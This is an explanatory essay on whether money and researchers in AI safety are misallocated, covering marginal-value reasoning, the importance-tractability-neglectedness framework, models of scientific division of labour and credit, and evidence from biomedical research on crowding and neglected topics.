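# Misallocation in AI safety research: duplicated work, neglected approaches and the concentration of money and talent

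## What misallocation means in AI safety research

AI safety research is work on how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. Technical research deals with the systems themselves, and *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, a survey of the field's research agendas, defines it as work intended to prevent very competent systems from having large unintended effects on the world. Some technical researchers work on interpretability, which means explaining a model's behaviour from its internal computations. Others test models for dangerous behaviour or build tools to monitor them in use. Much of this work is motivated by the worry that a system could be misaligned, meaning it could pursue goals its developers did not intend. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025), a call for technical projects from a large philanthropic funder, singled out that risk.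 Governance researchers study laws, standards and treaties that might contain the danger. Advocates press governments and companies to adopt such measures, and training programmes such as BlueDot Impact bring in newcomers.

Philanthropists, AI companies and governments fund AI safety research. Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is by far the largest philanthropic funder in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest of the field's funders. AI companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI employ their own safety teams. Governments contribute through research grants and bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. The three sources sometimes pool their money, as in the institute's Alignment Project, whose funders include philanthropies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft.

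Several people in the field complain that this money and labour go to the wrong places. Judging that complaint requires some account of where the money and labour should go.

### The marginal condition

Misallocation is a division of money or people that would achieve more if some were moved from one use to another. An allocation of money is efficient when the next dollar would do equal good in every approach that receives funding. If the next dollar would do more good in approach B than in approach A, moving money from A to B is a gain until the next dollar would do equal good in both. An efficient allocation can leave an approach unfunded if the first dollar spent on it would do less good than a dollar spent elsewhere.

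Misallocation depends on marginal value, the good that the next dollar or researcher adds, which can be very different from the average value of those already there. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, gives the example of mass immunisation of children. Immunisation is extremely effective, but governments and large foundations already pursue it vigorously, so a new donor may well do more good elsewhere. People tend to take the best opportunities first, which leaves less valuable ones for later donors.

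Suppose that approach A yields 2√x units of good from a share x of the budget, and approach B yields √x from the same share. Both have diminishing returns, because four times the money produces only twice the result. If A gets x and B gets 1 − x, an extra dollar does good at a rate of 1/√x in A and 1/(2√(1 − x)) in B. These rates are equal when A has four times as much money as B, so the best split is 80/20, which yields about 2.24 units.

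Now suppose the field splits its money 95/5. The total falls to about 2.17, a small loss of roughly 3 percent, even though the next dollar would do more than twice as much good in B as in A. An even split would lose about 5 percent. But if everyone has underrated B and it is really worth as much as A, the best split is 50/50, and the 95/5 split loses about 15 percent.

| What B yields (A yields 2√x) | Best split, A/B | Loss from a 95/5 split |
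|---|---|---|
| 0.46√x | 95/5 | none |
| √x | 80/20 | 3% |
| 2√x | 50/50 | 15% |
| 4√x | 20/80 | 36% |

So unequal shares alone do not prove misallocation. A 95/5 split between A and B is right if B is a bit less than a quarter as productive as A, but a serious mistake if B is the better approach. The most important factor is how good the neglected approach would be if more people worked on it, and counting the money does not measure that.

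The exact shares depend on the shape of the curve. 80,000 Hours thinks that returns most likely diminish logarithmically, and if A and B followed logarithmic curves with the same two-to-one weights, the best split would be about 67/33. Returns may even rise at first, if a new line of work needs several people before it produces anything. 80,000 Hours says this might happen at very small scales. In that case the next dollar test is misleading, because one more dollar in B would achieve almost nothing even though a few million might achieve a great deal.

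Nobody knows B's worth in advance, which is a reason to spend something on finding out. Suppose B is equally likely to be worthless or as good as A. A funder who must decide without knowing which does best by giving 80 percent to A and 20 percent to B, and gets 2.24 units on average. A funder who could find out first would put everything into A if B were worthless and split the money evenly if B were as good, averaging 2.41 units, about 8 percent more. A cheap pilot project in an unpromising area can therefore be worth funding even if it fails.

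The condition also applies to people, separately from money. If B has funders but no one able to lead a project, more money will achieve little there, while one more capable person could achieve a lot. A field can therefore divide its money about as well as it can, given its supply of people, and still have those people working in the wrong places.

### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

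Since no one can observe the value of the next dollar directly, funders and career advisers often break it into parts. The usual tool is the importance, tractability and neglectedness framework, which Coefficient Giving created and which 80,000 Hours put into quantitative form with staff at the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research group at Oxford. (80,000 Hours calls the first two factors scale and solvability.) In that version:

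- Importance is the good done per percent of the problem solved.
- Tractability is the percent of the problem solved per percent increase in resources.
- Neglectedness is the percent increase in resources that one extra dollar represents.

Multiplying the three factors cancels the middle terms and leaves the good done per extra dollar. For example, fully solving a problem might be worth 1,000 units of good. If the world spends $10 million a year on it and doubling that would solve a tenth of the problem, the extra $10 million buys 100 units, or 10 units per million dollars. If the world already spent $100 million a year and doubling that would still solve only a tenth, each extra million would buy one unit.

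The advantage of working on a neglected problem depends on how quickly returns diminish. Under logarithmic returns, doubling a budget solves the same amount whatever its size, so a problem with a tenth of the money offers ten times as much per dollar. Under the square-root curve of the earlier example, it offers only about three times as much. If returns did not diminish at all, it would offer no advantage, because each doubling of the larger budget would solve ten times more and cancel out the difference in neglectedness. This lends some support to the complaint in *Against neglectedness*, a critique of the 80,000 Hours version, that the version's definitions give neglectedness too much weight.

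In everyday speech, a neglected problem is one that few people work on. *Importance, Neglectedness, Tractability (Effective Altruism Definitions Sequence)* reports that effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, use the word for how much good one additional person would do. That is close to what importance, neglectedness and tractability are meant to estimate together. In the useful sense, which lies between these two, a problem is neglected when it receives few resources relative to its importance and to how much progress effort can make on it. 80,000 Hours adds that a shortage of resources is a good sign only if others stay away for bad reasons. Research on ageing, for example, receives little money compared with the harm ageing does, but this is partly because many scientists think the problem is very hard.

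80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* extends the framework, which was built to compare whole problems, to projects within one area, such as malaria research and HIV research. Comparing projects is harder within AI safety. Most approaches aim to prevent the same catastrophes, so importance separates them less than it separates AI safety from, say, global health, and the argument shifts to tractability. The same essay on definitions observes that disputes over strategy within a cause tend to be about tractability and can get vicious. According to 80,000 Hours, tractability is also typically the hardest of the three factors to score, because it requires a forecast.

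The scores are also coarse. 80,000 Hours uses a scale on which two points stand for a factor of ten. It treats a difference of three points or fewer between two problems as a close call, and is reasonably confident only when the difference is at least four points, or a hundredfold. In the example above, the next dollar did a little over twice as much good in B as in A, or a little over four times as much when B was as good as A. Scores of this kind would not detect either gap.

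Even a count of resources depends on whose effort it includes. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* aimed to show funders what others had already funded and for how much, and reported that this was hard. Gavin Leech, in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, argued that the usual figures leave out academic work on the safety of present-day systems, some of which overlaps with work on more advanced ones, and that the field is therefore less neglected than its advocates claim. Likewise, a single approach that hardly appears in philanthropic grant records may have many people working on it in universities or companies. 80,000 Hours usually counts only deliberate effort and adjusts for the rest when it estimates tractability, reasoning that others will already have tried many of the promising ideas. This is reasonable in principle, but it adds another unknown to tractability,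 which is already the hardest factor to estimate.

### Duplication, replication and independent attempts

Duplication is wasteful when two teams do substantially the same work without adding to each other's results. If two organisations each compile the same price history of computer chips from the same sources, the second table is almost no use to anyone who has the first.

Replication means deliberately repeating a study to check whether its result holds. Even an identical repetition is useful, because readers learn how far to trust the finding. Even the second price table would have some value as a check if its compilers had used different sources and compared the answers.

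Independent attempts at a hard problem have a different purpose, which is to raise the odds that somebody succeeds. If one team has a 10 percent chance of solving a problem, three such teams have about a 27 percent chance that at least one will solve it, provided their chances are independent. If all three rely on the same assumption and would succeed or fail together, the chance stays at 10 percent. Engineers of safety-critical software sometimes build in this kind of redundancy deliberately by having separate teams write programs to the same specification, then taking a majority vote of the programs' outputs.

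Different kinds of overlapping work can look the same from the outside, because each can appear as several papers on one topic within a year. Telling them apart requires knowing what each team knew about the others and what the later result added.

### Concentration of funders, topics and employers

"Concentration" also has several meanings. One is that a few donors supply most of the money. The risk is that the whole field neglects what one organisation overlooks, and that an applicant it turns down has nowhere else to go. Counting organisations can understate the problem. Manifund's table lists thirteen funders, but money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz reaches the field through at least three of them: Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and a newer grant platform called Lightcone Commons. New donors won't necessarily spread the money out. Semafor's *Coefficient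 Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* reported that Coefficient Giving and the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI, should be the two main channels for the coming wave of philanthropy.

Concentration of topics means that a few lines of research absorb most of the effort, whoever pays for it. It can occur without concentration of funders, since thirty independent donors could all support the same fashionable agenda. A single dominant donor could also deliberately spread its money across thirty different agendas. The 80/20 example applies most directly to concentration of topics, because returns diminish as more effort goes into the same topic.

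An AI company that employs a large share of safety researchers can decide what they study and what they may publish. Its staff might cover a wide range of topics and still neglect work that the company doesn't want to do or can't do credibly, such as auditing itself.

### The three claims

Critics of the present allocation make three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

One form of misallocation is that teams duplicate each other's work. *Degree of duplication and coordination in projects that examine computing prices*, a question on the forum LessWrong, listed a growing number of groups looking into historical hardware prices and progress in AI, and tentatively raised the worry that they were each doing much of the work in-house. To establish that this was misallocation, someone would have to show that the later efforts added little and that the people involved could have done something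 more useful instead.

The claim that good strategies go neglected has more prominent backers, including the largest funder. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* (2025), by the head of Coefficient Giving's AI governance and policy team, says that perhaps most of the activities that would improve the outcome of advanced AI have no significant project behind them. The gaps it names include better incident reporting, software to stop the theft of AI models and technology for verifying international treaties. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* says that dozens of projects need someone to start them, and *Project Tailwind*, Coefficient Giving's call for founders, refers to "critical, basic problems that no one owns".

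These are recruiting notices, and stressing the gaps helps to recruit. *Build something important*, the list of ideas that goes with Coefficient Giving's call, is more careful. It says that listing an idea means the funder wants to pay for more work on it, not that nobody is working on it. This still implies that more money should go to the idea, but the case is weaker than if nobody were working on it. The 2025 appeal attributed the gaps mainly to a lack of promising applications, which would mean the shortage is more of founders than of money.

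Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had earlier argued that a very different problem was neglected. He said current research proposals mostly fail to address a central difficulty, which is that a system's alignment may break down just as its abilities increase sharply. Someone persuaded by this argument would not assign an additional researcher to building an incident database.

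The remaining claim is that talent is concentrated. John Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) compares the large majority of AI safety researchers and activists to the drunk in the old joke who looks for his keys under the streetlight because that is where he can see. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) focuses instead on where people work. It says that there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and that many people, especially staff at the leading AI companies, could achieve more by starting their own.

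Researchers who don't know where the hard part of alignment lies have good reason to start with tractable problems, just as someone with no idea where he lost his keys should start looking under the streetlight. The drunk in the joke is wrong to look there because he knows he dropped his keys in the park. Wentworth is fairly sure he knows where the hard part lies, but many of the researchers he criticises would say that nobody does yet.

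## What models of scientific choice predict about crowding and duplication

Researchers can crowd into one approach even when each chooses sensibly. Economists and philosophers have built mathematical models of how this happens and what might prevent it. Their examples come from other fields, but some of the conditions that lead to crowding in the models also hold in AI safety.

### Prizes and the division of labour

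In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, the philosopher Kitcher (1990) imagined a group of chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule. They can either use X-ray crystallography or build physical models by guesswork. Everyone agrees that crystallography is more likely to work, so every chemist who simply wants to use the best method picks it. If crystallography fails on this molecule, nobody will find the structure.

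To work out a better split, Kitcher gave each method a return function, which is the chance that the method succeeds if n people use it. One of his functions is p(1 − e^(−kn)). The ceiling p is the chance of success with unlimited labour, and k measures how fast extra people bring the method close to that ceiling. He also assumed, to keep the algebra short, that the two methods can't both work, so the community's chance of success is the sum of the two chances. If there are N chemists, and the better and worse methods have ceilings p₁ and p₂, the next person does equal good in either method when the number using the better one is

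n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

Suppose there are 20 chemists, the ceilings are 60 percent for crystallography and 30 percent for model-building, and k is 0.2. Then n is 11.7, and the best split in whole people is 12 on crystallography and 8 on model-building.

Now suppose the chemists care only about winning a prize, and everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win it. A chemist's chance of winning is the method's chance of success divided by the number of people using it. With all 20 on crystallography, each has about a 3 percent chance. Someone who switched to model-building would have more than 5 percent, because she would have no rivals there. Chemists keep switching until 15 use crystallography and 5 build models. At that point each has a nearly 4 percent chance, and nobody gains by switching.

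| How the 20 chemists choose | Crystallography / model-building | Chance that someone finds the structure |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone uses the more promising method | 20 / 0 | 58.9% |
| Everyone pursues the prize | 15 / 5 | 76.0% |
| A planner maximises the chance of success | 12 / 8 | 78.5% |

So ambition leads chemists to divide themselves among the methods almost as well as a planner would divide them. Slightly too many still use crystallography, because a chemist who takes up a method may win a prize that would otherwise have gone to a colleague, which benefits her but not the community.

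Ambition is less effective at spreading scientists across methods if a method achieves little until several people are using it. Kitcher allowed for this with an S-shaped return function. Suppose there are 100 chemists, the ceilings are the same as before, and each method needs 20 people to reach its ceiling. If everyone uses crystallography, each chemist has a 0.6 percent chance of the prize. A chemist who left to build models alone would have only a 0.2 percent chance, so nobody leaves. But if ten left together, each would have a 1.5 percent chance, and the community's chance of success would rise from 60 to 75 percent, because the 90 who stayed would still be more than crystallography needs. Kitcher's remedy was a laboratory director who can move a whole group at once.

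Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, applied this kind of reasoning to the priority rule, the convention that credit goes to whoever publishes a result first. Strevens defended the rule as a way of steering people to where they do the most good, even though it looks harsh to give someone who finishes a week late almost nothing for the same work. The defence was that a second discovery of the same thing usually adds little.

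For example, suppose two programmes are pursuing the same discovery and have independent chances of 60 and 30 percent of making it. If every success earned full credit, the stronger programme would offer twice as much expected credit as the weaker one. If only the first success earns credit, and each programme is equally likely to finish first when both succeed, the chances of earning it fall to 51 and 21 percent, so the stronger programme offers about 2.4 times as much. The priority rule therefore moves people toward the stronger programme and away from one whose success would often come too late to matter.

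This defence assumes that a second success is almost worthless, which is true only if the original finding was right. Romero (2017), in *Novelty versus Replicability*, objected that Kitcher and Strevens had implicitly assumed that findings replicate. He doubted this because of evidence from studies of science, and argued that the priority rule systematically discourages researchers from checking earlier findings.

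### How credit is shared

In *Mechanisms for (mis)allocating scientific credit*, the computer scientists Kleinberg and Oren (2011) modeled researchers who choose among projects of different value. In the basic version, those who succeed on the same project split the credit evenly.

Suppose two researchers are both certain to succeed at whatever they try. Project A is worth 10 to society and project B is worth 4.

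| Choice | Credit to each researcher | Value to society |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose A | 5 and 5 | 10 |
| One chooses A, the other B | 10 and 4 | 14 |
| Both choose B | 2 and 2 | 4 |

Society does best if one researcher works on A and the other on B, for a total of 14. But the researcher on B would get 4, and could get 5 by moving to A. So both choose A, and society gets only 10, because the second researcher on A adds nothing.

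Raising the credit for B above 5 solves the problem. If B carries 6 units of credit, one researcher will choose it rather than share A, and society gets the full 14, even though B is still worth only 4. Cutting the credit for A below 8 would work equally well. But raising the credit for B above 20 would overshoot, because both researchers would then choose B and society would get only 4.

According to *Incentives in Choosing Academic Research Projects*, a student report by Carmon, Fosli and Gruver (2018) that extends the model, Kleinberg and Oren proved that this kind of crowding loses at most half of the best possible total when researchers split credit evenly. The loss can come close to half. If ten researchers could all succeed on one project worth 10, or each take a different project from a list that also includes nine worth just under 1, they would all choose the big one, because an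 equal share of its credit is worth 1. Society would get 10 instead of almost 19.

But credit often doesn't split like that. If two groups publish very similar results at about the same time, later papers tend to cite both, and neither loses half its reputation. Carmon and colleagues showed that the limit disappears if everyone who makes the same discovery keeps full credit. Suppose ten researchers can choose among ten projects, one worth 1.1 and the others worth 1 each. All ten will choose the one worth 1.1, and society will get 1.1 instead of 10.1. The same thing can happen if researchers who make the same discovery each lose a tenth of their credit, provided the best project is worth slightly more than 1.1.

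Fear of being scooped, or having someone else publish the result first, works in the other direction. Carmon and colleagues added a penalty for the lost work and disappointment that being scooped causes. If researchers are equally able and the penalty is suitable, the best possible total is always less than 1.5 times what they achieve. Without the penalty, it can be almost twice as much. In simulations with 50 equally able researchers and 100 projects, the penalty produced nearly optimal divisions of labour. The harm that scooping does to researchers may therefore benefit the field, although its size in practice has to be measured. Caution about failure has no such benefit in the same report. If researchers refuse any project that is likely to fail, valuable but risky projects may have nobody working on them.

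In *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), the sociologist Robert Merton described how eminent scientists get more than their share of credit when they collaborate with lesser-known colleagues or make the same discovery at the same time. Kleinberg and Oren found that this kind of unfairness can reduce crowding. If an eminent researcher would take 7 of the 10 units of credit for project A, a newcomer would get only 3 by joining, and would do better to choose project B and get 4.

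Whether the Matthew effect helps depends on what the newcomer gains from being near the eminent researcher. If working on a famous person's topic brings jobs, invitations or grants, those might be worth more than the lost credit, and the newcomer would then choose A. Bergstrom, Foster and Song (2016), in *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems*, note that Kleinberg and Oren also found cases in which the credit system isn't flexible enough to produce the best division of labour.

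### When parallel work pays

A second researcher on project A was useless because the first was certain to succeed, but success in research is rarely certain. If two teams each have an independent 10 percent chance of solving a problem, at least one succeeds 19 percent of the time, so the second team adds almost as much as the first. The second team adds nothing if the two would always succeed or fail together.

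Most real cases lie in between. Suppose that every team depends on one shared assumption, and that if it holds, the teams succeed or fail independently. In every row of the table below, a single team has a 10 percent chance of success, but the rows differ in how much of the doubt comes from the shared assumption.

| Chance that the shared assumption holds | Each team's chance if it holds | Two teams | Ten teams |
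|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 19% | 65% |
| 50% | 20% | 18% | 45% |
| 20% | 50% | 15% | 20% |
| 10% | 100% | 10% | 10% |

Adding teams cannot raise the chance of success above the chance that their shared assumption holds. A second team is worth having in every row except the last, but with ten teams the rows differ enormously. If most of the doubt concerns the assumption, an eleventh team should start from a different assumption, even if its approach looks somewhat less promising on its own.

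Parallel work can also be worthwhile when only one of the projects will be completed. The economist Richard Nelson argued in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Economics of Parallel Research and Development Efforts* (1961) that when early estimates are unreliable and early work is cheap, a developer may do best to start several designs and choose among them later. Suppose a finished design is equally likely to be worth 10 or nothing, finishing it costs 4, and a pilot costing 1 reveals which it is. One pilot gives an expected profit of 2. Two pilots give 2.5, because there is a 75 percent chance that at least one design is good. If pilots cost 2 each, a single pilot is better, with an expected profit of 1 compared with 0.5 for two.

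Self-interested researchers may start more parallel work than anyone needs. Bergstrom and colleagues modelled a race in which scientists decide whether to leave their usual work for a big problem. In their example, three linguists could try to decipher an ancient inscription. The winner gets 20. Entering costs 4, and each linguist who enters also gives up other work while racing. Alice, the most eminent, makes progress twice as fast as Bob, and Carol is slightly slower than Bob.

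If Alice works alone, her expected gain is 11. If Bob joins her, his expected gain is 1 and hers falls to 6. Their combined gain falls from 11 to 7 because Bob gives up his usual work to join, and most of what he can win would otherwise have gone to Alice. Carol would lose by joining them, so she stays out. Bob's effort cuts the expected time to a solution by a third, but if nobody needs the inscription solved quickly, it would have been better overall for him to stay with his usual work.

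### Sharing results quickly

Some models suggest that fast sharing among researchers has drawbacks, although it would at least stop them from repeating work that someone else had finished.

Kevin Zollman's *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010) models scientists who repeatedly choose between two methods without knowing which is better. Each scientist uses the method that currently looks better to them, then updates that judgment after seeing results from the colleagues they are in touch with. When everyone sees everyone else's results, the community settles on a method sooner but is more likely to choose the worse one. An unlucky run of results can lead all of them to abandon the better method, and then nobody produces the evidence that would correct the mistake.

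Suppose a new method really is better, but one trial in five makes it look worse. If five laboratories all rely on the same trial, the chance that they all drop the method is 20 percent. If each relies on its own trial, the chance is about 0.03 percent. The drawback is that some laboratories will use an inferior method for longer than they need to.

Zollman's motivating case was the theory that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. A large study in 1954 found no bacteria in stomach tissue, and most researchers gave up on the theory until Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s. However, *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) found that the effect is mostly confined to hard problems, where there are few researchers, little data and only a small difference between the methods. With plenty of data, open communities learn faster and are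 just as reliable.

Sharing partial results can also change who works on a problem. In the race that Bergstrom and colleagues describe, some scientists would work to the end if they could publish only the complete solution. If they can publish partial results, they may take the credit for the easy stages and leave. Fewer people then work on the hard part, and the solution can take longer. Sharing would speed up the solution if everyone had to stay in the race. Heesen (2017), in *The Incentive to Share in the Intermediate Results Game*, showed that scientists who care only about credit will publish each stage as soon as they finish it, as long as partial results earn enough credit.

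A different kind of model deals with how researchers respond to what others have found. Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, represented a research topic as a map. Each square is an approach, meaning a particular combination of question, instruments, analysis and background theory, and its height is the significance of what that approach would reveal. Simulated scientists start at random places on the low ground and can't see the hills until they reach them.

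Weisberg and Muldoon compared three ways of searching. Independent scientists ignore everyone else, keep going while the ground rises, and turn back and try another direction when it falls. Followers prefer squares that others have already visited, and mavericks avoid those squares. A community of followers did worse than one of independent scientists, and a community of mavericks did far better than either. Adding mavericks to a group of followers also made the followers more productive. Weisberg and Muldoon tentatively concluded that a science needs both cautious and adventurous researchers.

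The result attracted attention because it seemed to justify funding unconventional work, but it has not held up well. Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson, in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2015), identified errors behind it and argued that deliberately seeking novelty need not be the best strategy. Johanna Thoma, in *The Epistemic Division of Labor Revisited* (2015), pointed out that the original model implies that everyone should be a maverick, and attributed this to implausible assumptions. In her version, a mixture of explorers and followers can do best, which supports the original intuition for different reasons.

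The maverick's advantage also depends on the shape of the map. The original study used simple maps, and Weisberg and Muldoon acknowledged that more complex ones often have extra local peaks, where a searcher can get stuck. The study also included no penalty for moving to an untouched square. In practice, a researcher who changes approach may need new skills, a new grant and new colleagues, so the simulation is a poor guide to how many mavericks a field should fund.

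### How well the assumptions fit AI safety

The chemists in Kitcher's model choose their own methods, and only a prize attracts them. In AI safety, a few funders decide much of what a researcher can gain from a project. Concentrating funding in this way has two advantages. First, a funder can correct crowding directly. In the example of projects worth 10 and 4, it only has to make the lesser project worth more than 5 to a researcher, and Coefficient Giving's call for founders is roughly that kind of offer. Second, a funder can pay ten people to start together on an approach that would be hopeless for one, which is what Kitcher wanted laboratory directors to do.

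But a funder can cause crowding too. If it judged each of the 20 chemists by how promising their method was, it would fund crystallography 20 times and leave the community with a 59 percent chance of success. To reach the best split, it would have to consider what each new grant adds to those it has already made. If the funder misjudges a method, researchers who depend on its money have little reason to depart from its judgement. Several funders with different opinions would probably spread researchers more widely, though they might also pay for the same work twice without realising it.

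AI safety researchers often publish preprints and forum posts, which appear much sooner than journal articles. This should reduce accidental duplication, since researchers can see within days that someone else has a result. It also makes it easy for groups with similar findings to cite each other and all keep most of the credit, and Carmon and colleagues found the worst crowding under that condition. Researchers may also settle on an approach too early, particularly in a small field with hard problems and little data. Interpretability researchers' enthusiasm for sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's internal activity as features people may be able to name, could be an example.

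News of a discovery also reaches some scientists later than others. Rubin and Schneider (2020), in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, argued that the effects of the priority rule depend on how news spreads through a scientific community, and that the rule can put some scientists at a disadvantage. If the same is true of forums, a well-connected researcher's post could become the accepted source of an idea that a less known researcher had published earlier. The less known researcher would then have less reason to work on anything a well-connected group might also try. That might spread researchers across more approaches, as the Matthew effect sometimes does, or it might drive less known researchers out of the field.

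A more serious mismatch is that AI safety researchers often cannot tell when a problem has been solved. Kitcher assumed that anyone could recognise a correct answer, and in his example the search for a molecule's structure ends when somebody finds it. If Soares is right that a system's alignment may break down just as its abilities increase sharply, a method could pass every test on today's systems and still fail later. Researchers would then earn credit for methods that appear to work, and ambitious researchers would divide themselves among methods according to each one's chance of appearing to succeed, however the prize was adjusted.

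A second success may also be more valuable in AI safety than Strevens assumes in his defence of the priority rule. Once chemists know a molecule's structure, finding it again by another method does little more than confirm it. But two ways of detecting a dangerous model can protect better than one if they fail in different circumstances. Someone who develops such a second detector deserves more credit than the priority rule would give, and a field that followed the rule strictly would have too few backups.

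Time pressure strengthens the case for parallel work. Many safety results would be useful only if they arrived before developers built the systems they are meant for. Suppose the linguists have a deadline equal to half the time Alice would need on average. Alone, she has a 39 percent chance of meeting it, and Bob's help raises that to 53 percent. If the deadline is four times her average, his help raises her chance only from 98 percent to 99.8 percent. So people who expect dangerous systems soon should tolerate much more overlap than people who think there are decades left, and this difference in expectations may explain some disputes about duplication.

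A deadline also affects which approaches are worth trying. Kitcher assumed that the relative chances of the two methods are the same over any period. In AI safety, one approach might produce modest results within two years, while another produces nothing for ten years and then a great deal. A deadline of less than ten years would make the slower approach worthless. Uncertainty about the deadline is a reason to put some people on each.

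All the chemists in Kitcher's example also agree on the odds. AI safety researchers disagree about which approaches can work at all, and this can be useful. If 8 of the 20 chemists were wrongly convinced that model-building was the better method, the community would reach the ideal split without any prize. Kitcher gives the example of Alexander du Toit, a geologist who kept developing the theory of continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, when geophysical arguments seemed to rule it out. Even if du Toit was unreasonable, geology benefited from his work. *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth's complaint about researchers who choose problems because they are easy, implies that AI safety has too few people like du Toit. That could happen if newcomers take their opinions from the same few mentors and posts, even if those mentors disagree with each other.

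We can't tell whether a field is crowded just from a count of 15 chemists on crystallography and 5 on model-building, or from the 95/5 split between approaches A and B. If crystallography's ceiling is twice as high as model-building's, three chemists should move from crystallography to model-building, but if it is about seven times as high, none should.

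## What studies of other sciences show about crowding and concentration

How badly researchers crowd into the same topics depends on quantities such as how much money it takes to move a scientist to a new topic and how much credit a runner-up loses. These quantities are assumptions in the models, but economists and other researchers have estimated some of them. Most of the evidence comes from biomedicine, where public databases record grants, papers and individual discoveries in unusual detail.

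### The price of a change of topic

In the models, researchers switch projects as soon as another one offers them more credit. Real scientists who switch have to learn the new topic, and perhaps buy equipment and abandon half-finished work. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, estimated how much money it takes to make up for these burdens.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, mostly lets scientists propose their own topics. It also issues requests for applications on topics it wants more people to study. According to ACSH, an American science-advocacy group, Myers used NIH data from 2002 to 2009 and measured how similar each request was to a scientist's past work by comparing its wording with the scientist's published abstracts. Scientists mostly apply to requests that resemble what they already do. If it takes much more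 money to attract scientists whose past work is slightly less similar to a request, changing direction must be hard for them.

Myers concluded that even a small change of topic requires substantial funding. A 2018 draft put the requirement at a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year, to move a scientist by one standard deviation, which Myers described as a qualitatively small difference. This implies a starting point of about $330,000 a year. The estimate is reported in *The elasticity of science* (2018), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, but the published abstract omits it, so it is safer to treat it as a rough indication.

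Targeted funding can be worthwhile even when switching costs are high. In the draft, Myers judged the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research to be about the same, but in the published version he wrote that the extra cost "may be more than offset" because more productive scientists pursue the targeted grants. The later conclusion doesn't account for the loss to other topics. If productive scientists leave other work to pursue a targeted grant, science as a whole gains less than the targeted topic does.

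### Genes that nobody studies

Biologists have a nearly complete list of human genes, so they can count the papers on each one, including those with hardly any. *Functionally Enigmatic Genes* (2014) reported that after two decades of intense work, more than a third of protein-coding genes had almost no literature or known function.

Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018), in *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, tried to explain this. They could predict the number of papers about a gene well from a small set of its chemical, physical and biological properties, along with what biologists know about related genes in laboratory organisms. They could also predict when the first paper would appear, how much NIH money the gene would attract and whether anyone would develop drugs against it.

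A natural explanation is that some of these properties make a gene easier to work with. If so, geneticists have been choosing genes partly for convenience, which can be reasonable. Predicting which genes scientists ignore also doesn't tell us which of them would have been worth studying, and the title calls them only *potentially* important.

Better evidence comes from tracing when researchers leave these genes out. Modern experiments often test thousands of genes at once and flag those that seem to matter. *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline* (2024) cites earlier findings that such experiments frequently flag understudied genes. Teams leave them out afterwards, when they summarise their results and write mostly about the well-studied genes on the list. Later researchers then follow those write-ups. The experiment has already found the understudied genes by this stage, so the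 difficulty of finding them can't explain the omission. The choice may still be sensible for each team, because it is much easier to explain a result about a gene that readers have heard of.

The pattern also appeared in early COVID-19 research. *COVID-19 research risks ignoring important host genes due to pre-established research patterns* (2020) compared the early literature with genome-wide data on which human genes might be involved. Researchers had largely ignored the genes identified in the data unless they were already well studied. It was too early to know how much any of these genes mattered, and some teams may have been working on them but not yet published. Stoeger was an author of both follow-ups, so neither is an independent replication.

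### After a star dies

Researchers may also avoid a topic because an eminent scientist already works on it. This is hard to test, since eminent scientists tend to choose good topics. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, avoided this problem by studying the deaths of such scientists, which usually have nothing to do with the topic's prospects.

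Azoulay and colleagues identified 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at a median age of 61. For each paper that a scientist had published as head of a laboratory in the last five years of life, they used an algorithm to gather articles on very similar subjects, and treated each collection as a subfield. They then compared the 3,076 subfields that had lost an eminent scientist with 31,142 subfields of similar scientists who were still alive. The two groups had followed similar paths until the deaths, and the results held both for sudden deaths and for deaths after long illnesses.

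| Papers in the subfield | Change after the star's death, relative to the comparison group |
|---|---|
| By the star's former collaborators | −20.7% |
| By everyone else | +8.6% |
| By everyone else, counting only papers among the most cited 1% | +38% |
| All papers | +5.2%, too imprecise to rule out no change |

Collaborators had written only about 11 percent of the earlier papers, so the total didn't fall even though their output dropped sharply. The extra papers by non-collaborators came mostly from scientists who had published little or nothing in the subfield before. These newcomers worked on the subfield's central questions but drew on newer research and often didn't cite the star.

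The stars had rarely kept outsiders away by controlling money or journals. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 sat on NIH review panels and another three edited journals. Their eminence mattered more. Papers by non-collaborators rose by 13 percent after the death of a star with above-median citations, but by only 4 percent, which was not statistically significant, after the death of a less-cited star. Azoulay and colleagues inferred that outsiders had been unwilling to challenge a leading scientist.

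The star's collaborators may also have kept newcomers away. Among the more eminent stars, papers by non-collaborators rose 19 percent where the star's collaborators held a below-median share of the subfield's NIH funding, and 9 percent where they held more. This comparison is weaker evidence than the main result because subfields with well-funded collaborators may differ from the others in many ways.

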